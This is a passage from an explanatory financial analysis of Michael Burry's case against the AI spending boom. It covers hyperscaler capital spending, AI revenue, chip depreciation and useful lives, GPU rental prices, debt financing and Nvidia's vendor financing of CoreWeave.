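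The companies are running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the past year, down 70% from $209 billion the year before. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. The companies can borrow to keep investing, but they can't fund another spending increase of this size from their current cash flow.

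### What customers are paying

AI companies' revenue has also grown very quickly. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

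The hyperscalers' cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, are growing fast too. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled in a year and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had risen 48%. These figures shouldn't be added to the AI companies' revenue because the two partly overlap. When a customer pays Anthropic, for example, Anthropic spends much of the money on renting computers. AI companies also pay for computing with money from investors, so cloud revenue can exceed what end users are paying.

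*Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* offers a simple way to estimate how much revenue AI spending has to generate. Suppose a company spends $90 billion on equipment that lasts five years. It writes off $18 billion a year, and a 10% return for the people who financed the equipment costs another $9 billion. If the company keeps 70 cents of each dollar of AI revenue after running costs, it needs almost $40 billion a year in extra revenue to cover that $27 billion.

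The four companies are spending about $730 billion in 2026. The same arithmetic gives about $310 billion a year for that one year's spending, which is three times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July.

The true hurdle may be lower. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery, and about 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went into data centres, which Google expects to last between seven and 40 years. Meta and Google also earn money from AI that improves their advertising, but nobody reports that income separately. On the other hand, 70 cents is a generous assumption for a business with large electricity bills.

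Even if the real figure is half as large, AI revenue would have to grow several times over to pay for what companies are building in 2026 and 2027. That would normally be a strong point for Burry, but Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, about as fast as telecom companies wrongly believed internet traffic was growing. Its growth has since slowed from 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next. If that rate held, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

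Burry's essay looks wrong about 2026 if he meant that demand was already far too small. It could still be right about 2027 or 2028, when much of the capacity now on order will come into use.

### Burry's answer to "demand exceeds supply"

The usual reply to Burry is that the companies can't build fast enough. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the world was replacing its existing computers with ones suited to AI, which would take many years. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Microsoft had cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Anthropic mainly blamed a third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which a company would be unlikely to sign if cheap capacity were sitting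 unused.

In *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*, published in May, Burry (2026) agreed that Nvidia was enjoying strong demand, but argued that it came from a small group of buyers whose own needs were "distorted by a training and benchmarking phase that will not last". Training is the computing that produces a new model, and benchmarking is testing it against rivals. On this view, AI companies are buying chips mainly to compete with one another and will need fewer once that competition slows.

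Burry expects distortions in demand to grow as orders pass back through the supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Suppose AI companies need 100 chips a month but, fearing a shortage, order 120 from the cloud companies. Each supplier mistakes the increase for real growth and adds another 20%, so the cloud companies order 144 from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders 173 from its suppliers. When the fear passes the next month, the AI companies have 20 chips left over and order only 80. The cloud companies have 24 left over and order 56, and Nvidia has 29 left over and orders 27. Nvidia's orders have fallen by more than 80%, even though the AI companies needed 100 chips in both months.

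This argument is better than the one in the essay because it says fear of shortage causes the over-ordering, so a shortage no longer counts against it. But it is also harder to test, since strong orders fit both Burry's view and the opposite one. The most useful evidence would be how much computing goes into training versus running finished models for paying customers, but the hyperscalers don't separate the two in their results.

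Revenue is indirect evidence of how much demand for AI capacity comes from a temporary race to train models, because customers pay to use models, not to train them. Anthropic's growth rates imply that its revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before Burry wrote his post, and it more than tripled by the third quarter. That makes it less likely that a training race explains most of the demand. Companies could still be ordering more capacity than real growth requires, which is how the telecom glut came about.

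Burry's point about the small number of buyers has held up better. The Miami Herald reported his estimate that if Microsoft alone cut its spending on Nvidia chips by 20%, Nvidia's revenue would fall by about 4.2%, which implies that Microsoft accounts for about a fifth of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia could withstand one such cut, but the hyperscalers watch the same market and have similar shareholders, so they might well cut together. They bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter. If they had all bought 20% less, Nvidia's total revenue would have been about 10% lower.

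Nvidia's sales to other data-centre customers, including smaller cloud companies and industrial firms, almost tripled over the year to $47.5 billion. The broader customer base helps, but perhaps less than it appears to, because some of the smaller cloud companies rent their machines to the hyperscalers.

### How far the fibre comparison holds

The biggest difference from the telecom build-out is how much of the capacity is in use. Telecom companies had lit less than 5% of their fibre, whereas AI companies and cloud customers are queuing for chips. Nvidia told analysts in a November 2025 memo that even chips it had released in 2020 were still heavily used. Many telecom companies also laid cable for customers who never appeared, while the hyperscalers have large existing businesses and already sell most of what they build.

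The comparison with fibre works better for technical progress. Sending more signals down each strand made fibre capacity abundant without anyone laying more cable, and better software could do the same for chips. Meta said in October that it expected to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If the whole industry managed that, it could serve today's customers with a tenth of today's hardware. Whether a glut followed would depend on how much more people used AI as it became cheaper, and so far they have used a great deal more.

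New suppliers are also entering the market, as they did in undersea cable. Google now sells systems built on its own AI chips, and Chinese factories are adding memory-chip capacity. Nvidia could lose orders to Google, and Micron to the Chinese factories, even if total demand for AI computing is as high as Nvidia and Micron hope.

Chips go out of date with each new generation of technology, and fibre doesn't. The moomoo post takes this as a reason to dismiss the comparison, but it makes overbuilding worse for the owners of data centres. Owners eventually found customers for much of the unused fibre, whereas a chip that stands idle for several years will have lost much of its value by the time demand catches up. The effect on Nvidia is more mixed. Chips that wear out or fall behind need replacing, so a glut of them should clear sooner than the glut of cable did, and orders should recover sooner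 too. This is one reason to think Nvidia's shareholders might not have to wait as long as Cisco's, who waited more than two decades for their shares to recover.

### The memory cycle and the bet against Micron

Burry's bet against Micron is based on the same reasoning, applied to a business with a long record of gluts. He put the phrase "Memory Chips Misremembering" in the subtitle of a June newsletter post, which suggests he thinks investors have forgotten that record. In September he recommended the interview in which Acer's chief executive predicted a return to the usual cycle.

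The cycle comes from the time it takes to build a factory. One company's memory chips are much like another's, so prices depend heavily on whether there are too many or too few. In a shortage, prices and profits soar, so producers build more factories. These open a few years later, often at about the same time, and prices collapse. The producers have already paid for the factories, so they keep them running and sell for whatever they can get. In Micron's 2023 financial year, which followed a boom in sales of computers and phones, its revenue halved to $15.5 billion and it lost $5.8 billion.

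Micron's latest results are evidence against overbuilding. On September 30, 2026, two days after Burry announced his puts, the company reported about $150 billion of contracted future revenue and said it could see no end to the memory shortage. The shortage is weak evidence, because memory companies are usually short of chips just before a glut. The contracts matter more because in earlier cycles, buyers could often stop buying or demand lower prices when the market weakened, but a customer with a binding contract for several years has to keep paying. Micron could therefore keep earning well for some time after market prices fell.

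How binding the contracts are will depend partly on the customers' financial health, and Nvidia is probably one of the largest customers. Its commitments to buy memory alone had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Some of Micron's $150 billion therefore probably comes from those commitments, so the two companies' order books are not independent signs of demand, and both depend on the hyperscalers continuing to buy.

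This also means Burry's bets on the two companies partly work against each other. If AI spending dropped and the contracts held, Nvidia would have to pay for memory it couldn't use, while Micron would still get its money. If Nvidia escaped or renegotiated the contracts, more of the loss would fall on Micron. Burry could still make money on both bets, because investors tend to sell memory shares as soon as they expect memory prices to fall, well before profits do. His Micron puts expire in June 2027, so he needs investors to sell within months.

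## Do technology companies understate what their AI chips cost them?

The revenue that AI spending has to generate depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. In the earlier example, $90 billion of equipment that lasted five years had to generate almost $40 billion a year in extra revenue. If it lasted only three years, it would have to generate about $56 billion a year.

Burry argues that technology companies overstate their profits by assuming their chips will last much longer than they will. He is criticizing the accounts of Nvidia's customers, but Nvidia depends on those customers continuing to buy. *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he was still making the argument in November 2026, when Jensen Huang's exit from Nvidia was worrying investors.

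### How depreciation works

Through depreciation, a company spreads the price of its servers over the number of years it expects to use them, called their useful life, and deducts an equal share from each year's profit. If it buys $12 billion of servers, it deducts $2 billion a year with a six-year life, or $4 billion a year with a three-year life. The longer life therefore makes pre-tax profit $2 billion higher in each of the first three years. It makes profit $2 billion lower in each of the next three, because the three-year schedule would have nothing left to deduct.

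The company pays its suppliers the same $12 billion either way, so the choice of useful life does not change its cash flow.

If the company bought servers only once, investors would notice the reversal in year four, but companies that keep buying can go much longer without one. The table shows how much depreciating servers over six years instead of three adds to pre-tax profit, in billions of dollars.

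| Year | One purchase of $12 billion | $12 billion every year | $12 billion in year 1, growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +2 | +4 | +5 |
| 3 | +2 | +6 | +9.5 |
| 4 | −2 | +4 | +12.3 |
| 5 | −2 | +2 | +16.4 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | +22.6 |

In the last column, the first servers start to reduce profit in year four, but newer and larger purchases increase it by more. Since 2024, the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft has grown even faster than the purchases in that column. If the company in the last column stopped buying after year six, the longer life would still add $11 billion to its profit in year seven. It would then subtract $6 billion in year eight and $32 billion in year nine, after the boom has ended, when the company can probably least afford it.

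US accounting rules treat an asset's useful life as an estimate that a company can revise, and a revision applies only from then on. Alexander Parker of the investment firm Buxton Helmsley explains the rules in a guest essay on a finance newsletter (Parker, *The Useful Life Question*). A company that has used $12 billion of servers for two years on a four-year schedule has $6 billion left to charge, at $3 billion a year. If it extends the servers' life to six years, it spreads that $6 billion over four more years and charges $1.5 billion a year. It has to disclose how much the change added to that year's profit, but it does not recalculate earlier years. Someone comparing profits before and after the change would see a jump even though the business had not changed.

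### The $176 billion estimate

In November 2025 Burry wrote on X that the true useful life of AI chips and servers was two to three years. He estimated that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would understate depreciation by $176 billion in total between 2026 and 2028. He expected this to inflate reported profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta by 2028. He called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*.

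Working backwards from $176 billion gives a rough idea of the spending he had in mind. In the middle column of the table above, the first three years add up to $12 billion, exactly one year's purchases. So if the five companies spent the same amount on servers each year from 2026, a $176 billion gap would mean they were spending $176 billion a year. With a two-year life instead of three, about $117 billion a year would produce the same gap. Purchases before 2026 would change these figures somewhat.

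The companies are now spending far more than that. If half of the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft goes on servers, they are buying about $365 billion worth in 2026 and perhaps $500 billion worth in 2027. The next table shows how much a six-year schedule would understate depreciation on those purchases alone, depending on how long the servers actually last.

| True useful life | 2026 | 2027 | Total |
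|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $122 billion | $288 billion | $410 billion |
| 3 years | $61 billion | $144 billion | $205 billion |
| 4 years | $30 billion | $72 billion | $102 billion |
| 5 years | $12 billion | $29 billion | $41 billion |

If the chips last two to three years, as Burry assumes, his estimate now looks too low, because the gap could pass $176 billion a year before he expected. But the result depends almost entirely on that assumption. Assuming five years instead of three cuts the total by four fifths. Parker declined to endorse Burry's dollar figures for a similar reason, saying a proper estimate would have to track what hardware each company bought and when.

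*The Economist* calculated in September 2025 that a three-year schedule would cut the same five companies' annual pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8%, according to Roytburg. That is less than half of Burry's yearly average, most likely because *The Economist* looked at equipment the companies already had, while Burry included what they were going to buy.

Burry's own estimates also changed. In another analysis on X, he assumed a server life of 2.5 years and estimated that profits through 2028 would be overstated by up to 62% at Oracle, 31% at Amazon, 30% at Meta and 16% at Microsoft, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms*. Raising Oracle's overstatement from 26.9% to 62% increases the missing depreciation from about 21% to about 38% of reported profit. Shortening the assumed life from three years to 2.5 doesn't fully explain that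 increase, because it raises the yearly understatement on new servers by only 40%. He may also have raised his forecast of Oracle's spending.

### Why the correction could come as a write-off

In the same analysis, Burry warned of write-offs. A company that depreciates its assets too slowly overstates their value, and he estimated that the overstatement would exceed $226 billion by 2028. He conceded that a $50 billion write-off might look insignificant for a company worth $3 trillion, but said that "it will loom larger should it come to that."

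The accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal describes the accounting test that determines whether a company must write down its chips (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). The company compares the chips' book value, the part of their cost not yet depreciated, with all the cash it expects to get from using and eventually selling them. It must write them down only if the expected cash is lower, and it then writes them down to what a buyer would pay.

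After two years of depreciation on a six-year schedule, the $12 billion of servers have a book value of $8 billion. Suppose a buyer would pay $5 billion for them. If the company expects them to bring in $9 billion over their remaining life, it reports no loss. If it lowers that forecast to $7 billion, it has to write them down to $5 billion and report a $3 billion loss at once. Management makes the forecast, and Rajgopal notes that such forecasts tend to be optimistic. A company could therefore report no loss for years and then a large one when it lowers its forecast.

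### The useful lives in the annual reports

Companies have clearly lengthened the useful lives they assume for their equipment. Altimetry, an investment research firm, calculated that the average at big technology companies rose from 3.6 years in 2020 to 5.7. On $12 billion of servers, that cuts yearly depreciation from $3.3 billion to $2.1 billion. The table combines Parker's record of the changes with the latest figures from *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article on a technology and markets website.

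| Company | Useful life of servers now | Main changes | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | two to six years | from four to six years in July 2022 | operating profit up about $3.7 billion in the first year (forecast) |
| Alphabet | generally six years | from four to six years in 2023 | net profit up $3.0 billion in 2023 |
| Meta | five to 5.5 years | most servers to 5.5 years in January 2025 | net profit up $2.6 billion in 2025 |
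| Amazon | six years, or five for some | from five to six years in January 2024; some back to five in January 2025 | operating profit up about $0.9 billion in early 2024 (forecast); net profit down $1.0 billion in 2025 |
| Oracle | six years, according to press summaries | – | – |
| CoreWeave | six years | from five to six years in January 2023 | costs down $20 million in 2023 |

None of these companies reports a separate useful life for AI chips. The figures cover servers and network equipment together, so six years could be reasonable for ordinary servers but too long for AI chips.

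The dates weaken Burry's suggestion that companies extended the useful lives of their servers to protect their profits from AI costs. Microsoft extended them four months before ChatGPT was released, when most of its servers were ordinary ones, and Alphabet announced its extension only a few months after Microsoft. Burry's case is stronger for the period that followed, because both companies filled their data centres with AI chips and kept a useful life of up to six years.

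Meta's decision fits Burry's argument better, because the company extended the useful lives of its equipment in January 2025, in the middle of the AI boom. On the same day, Amazon shortened the useful life of some of its servers and network equipment, citing the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million in the previous quarter, mainly for retiring equipment early. It forecast that the shorter life would cost it $0.7 billion in 2025, but the extra depreciation came to $1.4 billion.

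Parker considers the contrast between Amazon and Meta the most important fact in the debate. He thinks it shows that the difference in reported profit came from the freedom companies have in estimating how long their servers will last. That may go too far, because the two companies use their servers differently. Amazon rents computing power to customers, many of whom want the newest chips. Meta runs its own services and can move an older chip from training models to choosing which advertisements to show. Six years might be too long for Amazon's AI servers while 5.5 years is about right for Meta's.

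The companies' estimates could be too optimistic, but the word "fraud" is hard to justify on this evidence. The companies announced the changes and disclosed the effects, and Parker notes that outside auditors accepted both Amazon's and Meta's estimates.

### How a chip reaches the end of its useful life

A chip can break, fall behind newer chips, or stop earning more than it costs to run. A chip that has fallen far behind may still work perfectly and make money, but people in this debate often treat all three as the same thing.

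Many of Nvidia's A100 chips, first released in 2020, still work. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after the chip's release, Long Yue reported. CoreWeave probably would not have signed it if it expected most of the chips to fail before then. But the A100s still in use are weak evidence of how many have broken, because they are the ones that survived. Newer chips may also age differently. Sherwood News pointed out that overheating delayed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, and might shorten their lives.

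Technical progress is a greater threat. Nvidia used to release a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months, but now releases one about once a year. Each generation does more computing for the same money and electricity, so a rival with newer chips can charge less. Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, told Roytburg's outlet that the real economic life of an AI chip is only one to two years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees. He said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

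Old chips can still be worth running. Suppose one rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour in electricity and upkeep. Its owner clears $1.50 an hour and should keep it on, however much it originally cost. But if the data centre has no spare power, the old chip may be worth replacing. Suppose new chips could use the same electricity to clear $5 an hour, and their purchase price, spread over their life, came to $2 an hour. The owner would then make $3 an hour by replacing the old chip, twice what it earns now.

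Chips tend to stay in use for less time when power is scarce and for longer when chips are scarce. Data centres have faced both shortages. Some in California stood idle in late 2025 while they waited for a grid connection, according to Jim Morrow of Callodine Capital, an investor who shares Burry's view. At the same time, customers were renting almost any chip they could get.

### Nvidia's memo and Burry's answer

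In November 2025, Nvidia sent analysts a seven-page memo replying to Burry. According to SemiWiki's summary, Nvidia wrote that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they last and stay in use. It added that A100s kept meaningful economic value well beyond two to three years. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had also rejected Burry's view of chip life when she presented the company's results that month (Fortune, 2025).

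Burry stood by his analysis, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025). In a newsletter post, he called Nvidia's memo "one straw man after another". Part of the memo defended how Nvidia depreciates its own equipment, which he had never criticized. He also dismissed the evidence about older chips, because he was worried about newer ones becoming obsolete from 2026 onwards (*'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says Nvidia's memo was 'disappointing'*). More generally, he argues that a chip can be in use without being profitable.

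Burry is right about that, but it supports his accounting claim less than he suggests. Rajgopal separates whether a company spreads a chip's cost too slowly from whether the chip was a good investment. Under accounting rules, a chip's useful life is how long the company expects to benefit from it. If a chip still clears $1.50 an hour in its sixth year, six years would be a fair useful life, even if its owner paid too much to ever earn a decent return. To show that the useful life is wrong, Burry needs evidence that chips will stop covering their running costs, or that owners will replace them early.

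Some evidence from Oracle suggests that chips can stay profitable longer than Burry assumes. Sherwood News cited a report by The Information that Oracle's chips from 2020 appeared to be helping its profit margins in 2025, while newer ones strained them. Burry's schedule would have written off the older chips by then. The strain from the newer chips is a worry for Oracle, but it could simply mean that Oracle paid a lot for them or was still installing them.

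### What rental prices show

Rental prices are the best public evidence of whether chips keep their value. Resale prices would be more direct evidence, but Rajgopal says the market for used AI chips is thin and its prices swing with shortages and gluts.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has the most useful price history. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives hourly rents per chip. Its index mixes short-term prices with contract prices and gives large cloud providers more weight.

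| Period | SemiAnalysis index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Burry made his claim when contract prices for H100s were close to their lowest. They had fallen by more than 40% in about two years, and if they had kept falling by the same amount each year, the chips would have been nearly worthless well before they were six years old. Prices recovered instead. By February 2026 SemiAnalysis listed H100s without a fixed contract as sold out, and the midpoint of the contract price range in March was almost 40% higher than in October.

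As a rough calculation, suppose a chip costs $40,000 and customers rent it 80% of the time. Its owner then needs about 95 cents per rented hour to cover depreciation over six years, or about $1.90 to cover it over three. At October 2025 rents, an owner using six years would have 50 cents to $1 an hour left for electricity, staff and interest, while most owners using three years would report a loss. At March 2026 rents, even owners using three years would have something left. The first H100s were more than three years old by then, so if Burry's two to three years were right for this chip, customers should have stopped paying much for it, but they were paying more than they had a year earlier.

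Huang made this point himself in September 2026. Ornn, a marketplace that tracks chip rents, had reported that H100 rents had risen 22% from the previous period. Huang reposted the figure with a comment that The Motley Fool called a clear rebuttal of Burry's claim.

The price rise shows that H100s were not already obsolete, but it is weaker evidence that they will stay useful for a full six years. In a shortage, customers rent old chips because they can't get new ones, so high rents today do not show what a chip will earn when supply is plentiful. CoreWeave's A100 contract is better evidence because it commits a customer until 2029. How much better depends on the rent, since CoreWeave would gain from any rent above the chips' running costs.

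Rents also depend on whether the companies renting the chips can keep paying. Jarc argued that demand for H100s stayed high mainly because a few AI companies were using investors' money to sell computing below cost. In 2026, rents rose while the price AI companies charge per token (a small chunk of text) fell sharply because of cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives his argument some support. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concluded that the industry was unlikely to make sustained profits any time soon. He also reported that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, according to data from Ramp, which tracks business spending.

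A chip's owner can make a good profit renting it to a customer who is losing money. If customers eventually refuse to pay such rents, the owner's forecasts will be wrong too. Hyperscalers that use chips for their own AI services are both owner and customer.

### Rents since October 2026

In mid-October H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices for newer chips then began to fall. SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips from its data centres, cut the price of small groups of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to $10 to $12, according to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to others at about $5 an hour, 23%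 below the market rate. By late November Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% from its mid-October peak, and H200 rents had fallen 16% and B200 rents about 9% since early November.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. In early December the same outlet reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). New US rules added to the oversupply by stopping Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which freed those chips for other customers.

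The fall looks modest compared with the rise before it. *The AI Bubble Is Holding Firm* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives Ornn's figure for B200 rent as $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis's figure rose from $5.52 to $6.62. An Ornn executive called the November decline a one-time dip. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that B200, H100 and H200 rents all rose in the last week of November, while B300 rents fell again.

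These indexes are only a rough guide. Around the start of December, the hourly price of a B200 ranged from $6.62 to $9.52 across four of them. Most of the data comes from smaller cloud companies, whereas the hyperscalers Burry accuses do more of their business through long contracts.

### Are the profits overstated in the early years?

Prices in long contracts suggest a more moderate version of Burry's claim. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly price of AI computing per megawatt, a measure of capacity based on electricity use. Customers paid about $40 million under contracts of three to six months, a little over $20 million under three-year contracts with the data-centre company IREN, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million under five-year contracts.

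A chip owner who accepts $18.7 million a year for five years gets $93.5 million in total. If the owner could earn $40 million in the first year from short rentals, it would take only about $13 million a year after that to match the total. Signing the long contract therefore suggests that the owner expected rents to fall by about two thirds. This estimate is too high, because owners will accept less in return for a guaranteed income, and some of the contracts date from before the 2026 price rise. Still, chip owners seem to expect their chips to earn much more when new than when old.

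If servers earn more in their early years, equal yearly charges are too low at the start, even when six years is the right life. Rajgopal notes that depreciation should ideally follow the pattern in which the benefits arrive. Suppose $12 billion of servers earn 35% of their lifetime income in the first year, then 25%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% in the next five. Charging the cost in the same proportions would put $9 billion in the first three years. Equal charges would put $6 billion there, and Burry's three-year life would put the full $12 billion. On these made-up but plausible numbers, equal charges overstate profits in the first three years by $3 billion, half the $6 billion that Burry's three-year life implies.

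The evidence therefore supports Burry's claim that the companies understate the cost of their chips. Longer useful lives have raised reported profits by billions of dollars, and rapid growth in spending hides the cost pushed into later years. The evidence does not support a life of two to three years for the A100 or H100, which have lasted longer than that. If five years is right for AI servers, as Amazon decided for some of its own, the understatement on purchases in 2026 and 2027 would be about $41 billion. That is a noticeable amount, but *The Economist*'s figures imply that the five companies earned around $325 billion before tax in 2025.

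The chips companies are buying now are a bigger risk than the old ones. They cost more, and companies are buying far more of them. JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Owners who rent them out at today's short-term prices have some protection, since Ornn estimates that a B200 brings in its purchase price in about nine months, before running costs. Owners tied to a low five-year rent, or still waiting for a grid connection, have much less protection. A B200 bought in late 2026 will reach the end of Burry's three years in late 2029, more than two years after the last of the September 2026 puts with known dates was due to expire.

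## How much does the AI build-out depend on debt and on suppliers funding their customers?

When Burry moved his forecast of a bust forward in September 2026, he argued that companies were borrowing to pay for a growing share of the AI build-out. He wrote, "If the spending stops or slows, it all comes apart."

Debt matters for timing because a company that borrows to build data centres has to keep finding willing lenders, who have less reason to be patient than shareholders do. If the company builds out of its own profits instead, it can carry on through a bad year as long as its board is patient. Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* (2025) explained that a lender needs only to get the loan back with interest. The lender earns nothing extra if AI succeeds spectacularly, but may lose most of the money if it fails.

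### From dearer loans to fewer chip orders

Suppose a developer plans to borrow $9 billion to build a $10 billion data centre, and expects $800 million a year in rent after running costs. At 6%, interest is $540 million a year, which leaves $260 million to repay the loan and give the owner a return. At 8.5%, interest is $765 million, which leaves only $35 million, so the developer drops the project.

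The tenant then doesn't order the chips it would have installed there. Nvidia loses that sale, and Micron loses the sale of the memory for those chips. If this happens at enough sites, the suppliers' revenue and share prices fall, and investors become less willing to fund AI companies. Those companies rent less computing, so lenders consider the tenants riskier and raise their rates again.

*The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (Axios, 2026) reported that the price of insuring Oracle's debt hit a record in July, as traders worried that cheap Chinese models would make renting out computing less profitable. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that investors were buying up credit default swaps on Oracle and CoreWeave by October. Christine Lagarde (2026), president of the European Central Bank, wrote to two members of the European Parliament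 on November 6 that the hyperscalers' large bond sales had raised their own borrowing costs in dollars and euros.

There is much less evidence of the second step, in which data centres go unfunded. In the same letter, Lagarde wrote that investors in the euro area had absorbed the new bonds smoothly. Amazon and Google still planned to spend more in 2027, and Nvidia was forecasting record revenue. A credit squeeze would take time to affect Nvidia's results, because customers ordered many of today's chips months ago. While chips are scarce, another buyer may also take the ones a struggling developer gives up, so Nvidia's sales would fall only if credit tightened enough to eliminate the excess demand.

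### Bonds, leases and promises

The Bank of England estimated in November that the largest cloud companies will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. With chip makers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the UK government.

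The Bank of England also estimated that the hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) have just over $4 trillion in total debts and commitments. The total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as ordinary debt, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The companies will get data centres and chips for much of the money, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

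The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was becoming more likely to spread to others. It also found that the spread had been limited so far and the UK financial system had been resilient. The ECB drew parallels with both the dot-com and subprime bubbles that same month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). But the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concluded that a fall in AI asset prices would do banks little direct harm. The ECB was more worried about investment funds and other lenders with close links to banks.

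Oracle shows how a company can take on large obligations without borrowing the money itself. In September 2025 it sold $18 billion of bonds. Over the next few weeks, banks arranged about $56 billion of loans for other companies to build data centres in New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin for Oracle's use. The technology blog dshr (2025) pointed out that only the $18 billion appeared as debt on Oracle's balance sheet. Oracle will pay rent on the data centres, which, like interest, it can't easily stop paying. Under US accounting rules, a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only once it begins, so until then investors have to look for it in the notes to the accounts.

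AI companies have made similar promises. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to the securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's current revenue. Revenue would have to keep growing to cover that, but much more slowly than it has been.

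Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to the hyperscalers' $4 trillion and Nvidia's $390 billion would count some of the same computing several times. Anthropic promises to rent computers from a cloud company, which promises to buy chips from Nvidia, which promises to buy memory from Micron. Because these promises are linked, one customer's failure to pay could leave several companies with bills they had expected someone else to cover. Oracle is especially exposed. In late 2025 it had $523 billion of contracted future revenue, and its deal with OpenAI was worth $300 billion, according to Tunguz, in *Is your AI funded by junk bonds*.

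### How Nvidia supports a customer that buys its chips

Nvidia uses some of its own financial strength to help customers buy from it. This is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees the debts of its customers. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave could not sell until early 2032, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The money moves as follows:

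1. Nvidia promises to pay for unsold capacity. It does not hand over any money yet.
2. Lenders see that CoreWeave will have income even if customers stay away, so they lend it money on better terms.
3. CoreWeave spends much of the loan on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records the sale as revenue.
4. If customers rent the chips, CoreWeave repays its lenders from the rent and Nvidia pays nothing. If they don't, Nvidia pays CoreWeave for the idle capacity, and CoreWeave uses the money to repay its lenders.

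In the bad case, Nvidia returns part of the money it received for the chips, but it may still come out ahead. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales as gross profit, so if the promise led to about $8.4 billion of extra chip sales, the profit would cover the full $6.3 billion. Nvidia gains less from such a deal during a shortage, because it could have sold the same chips to someone else.

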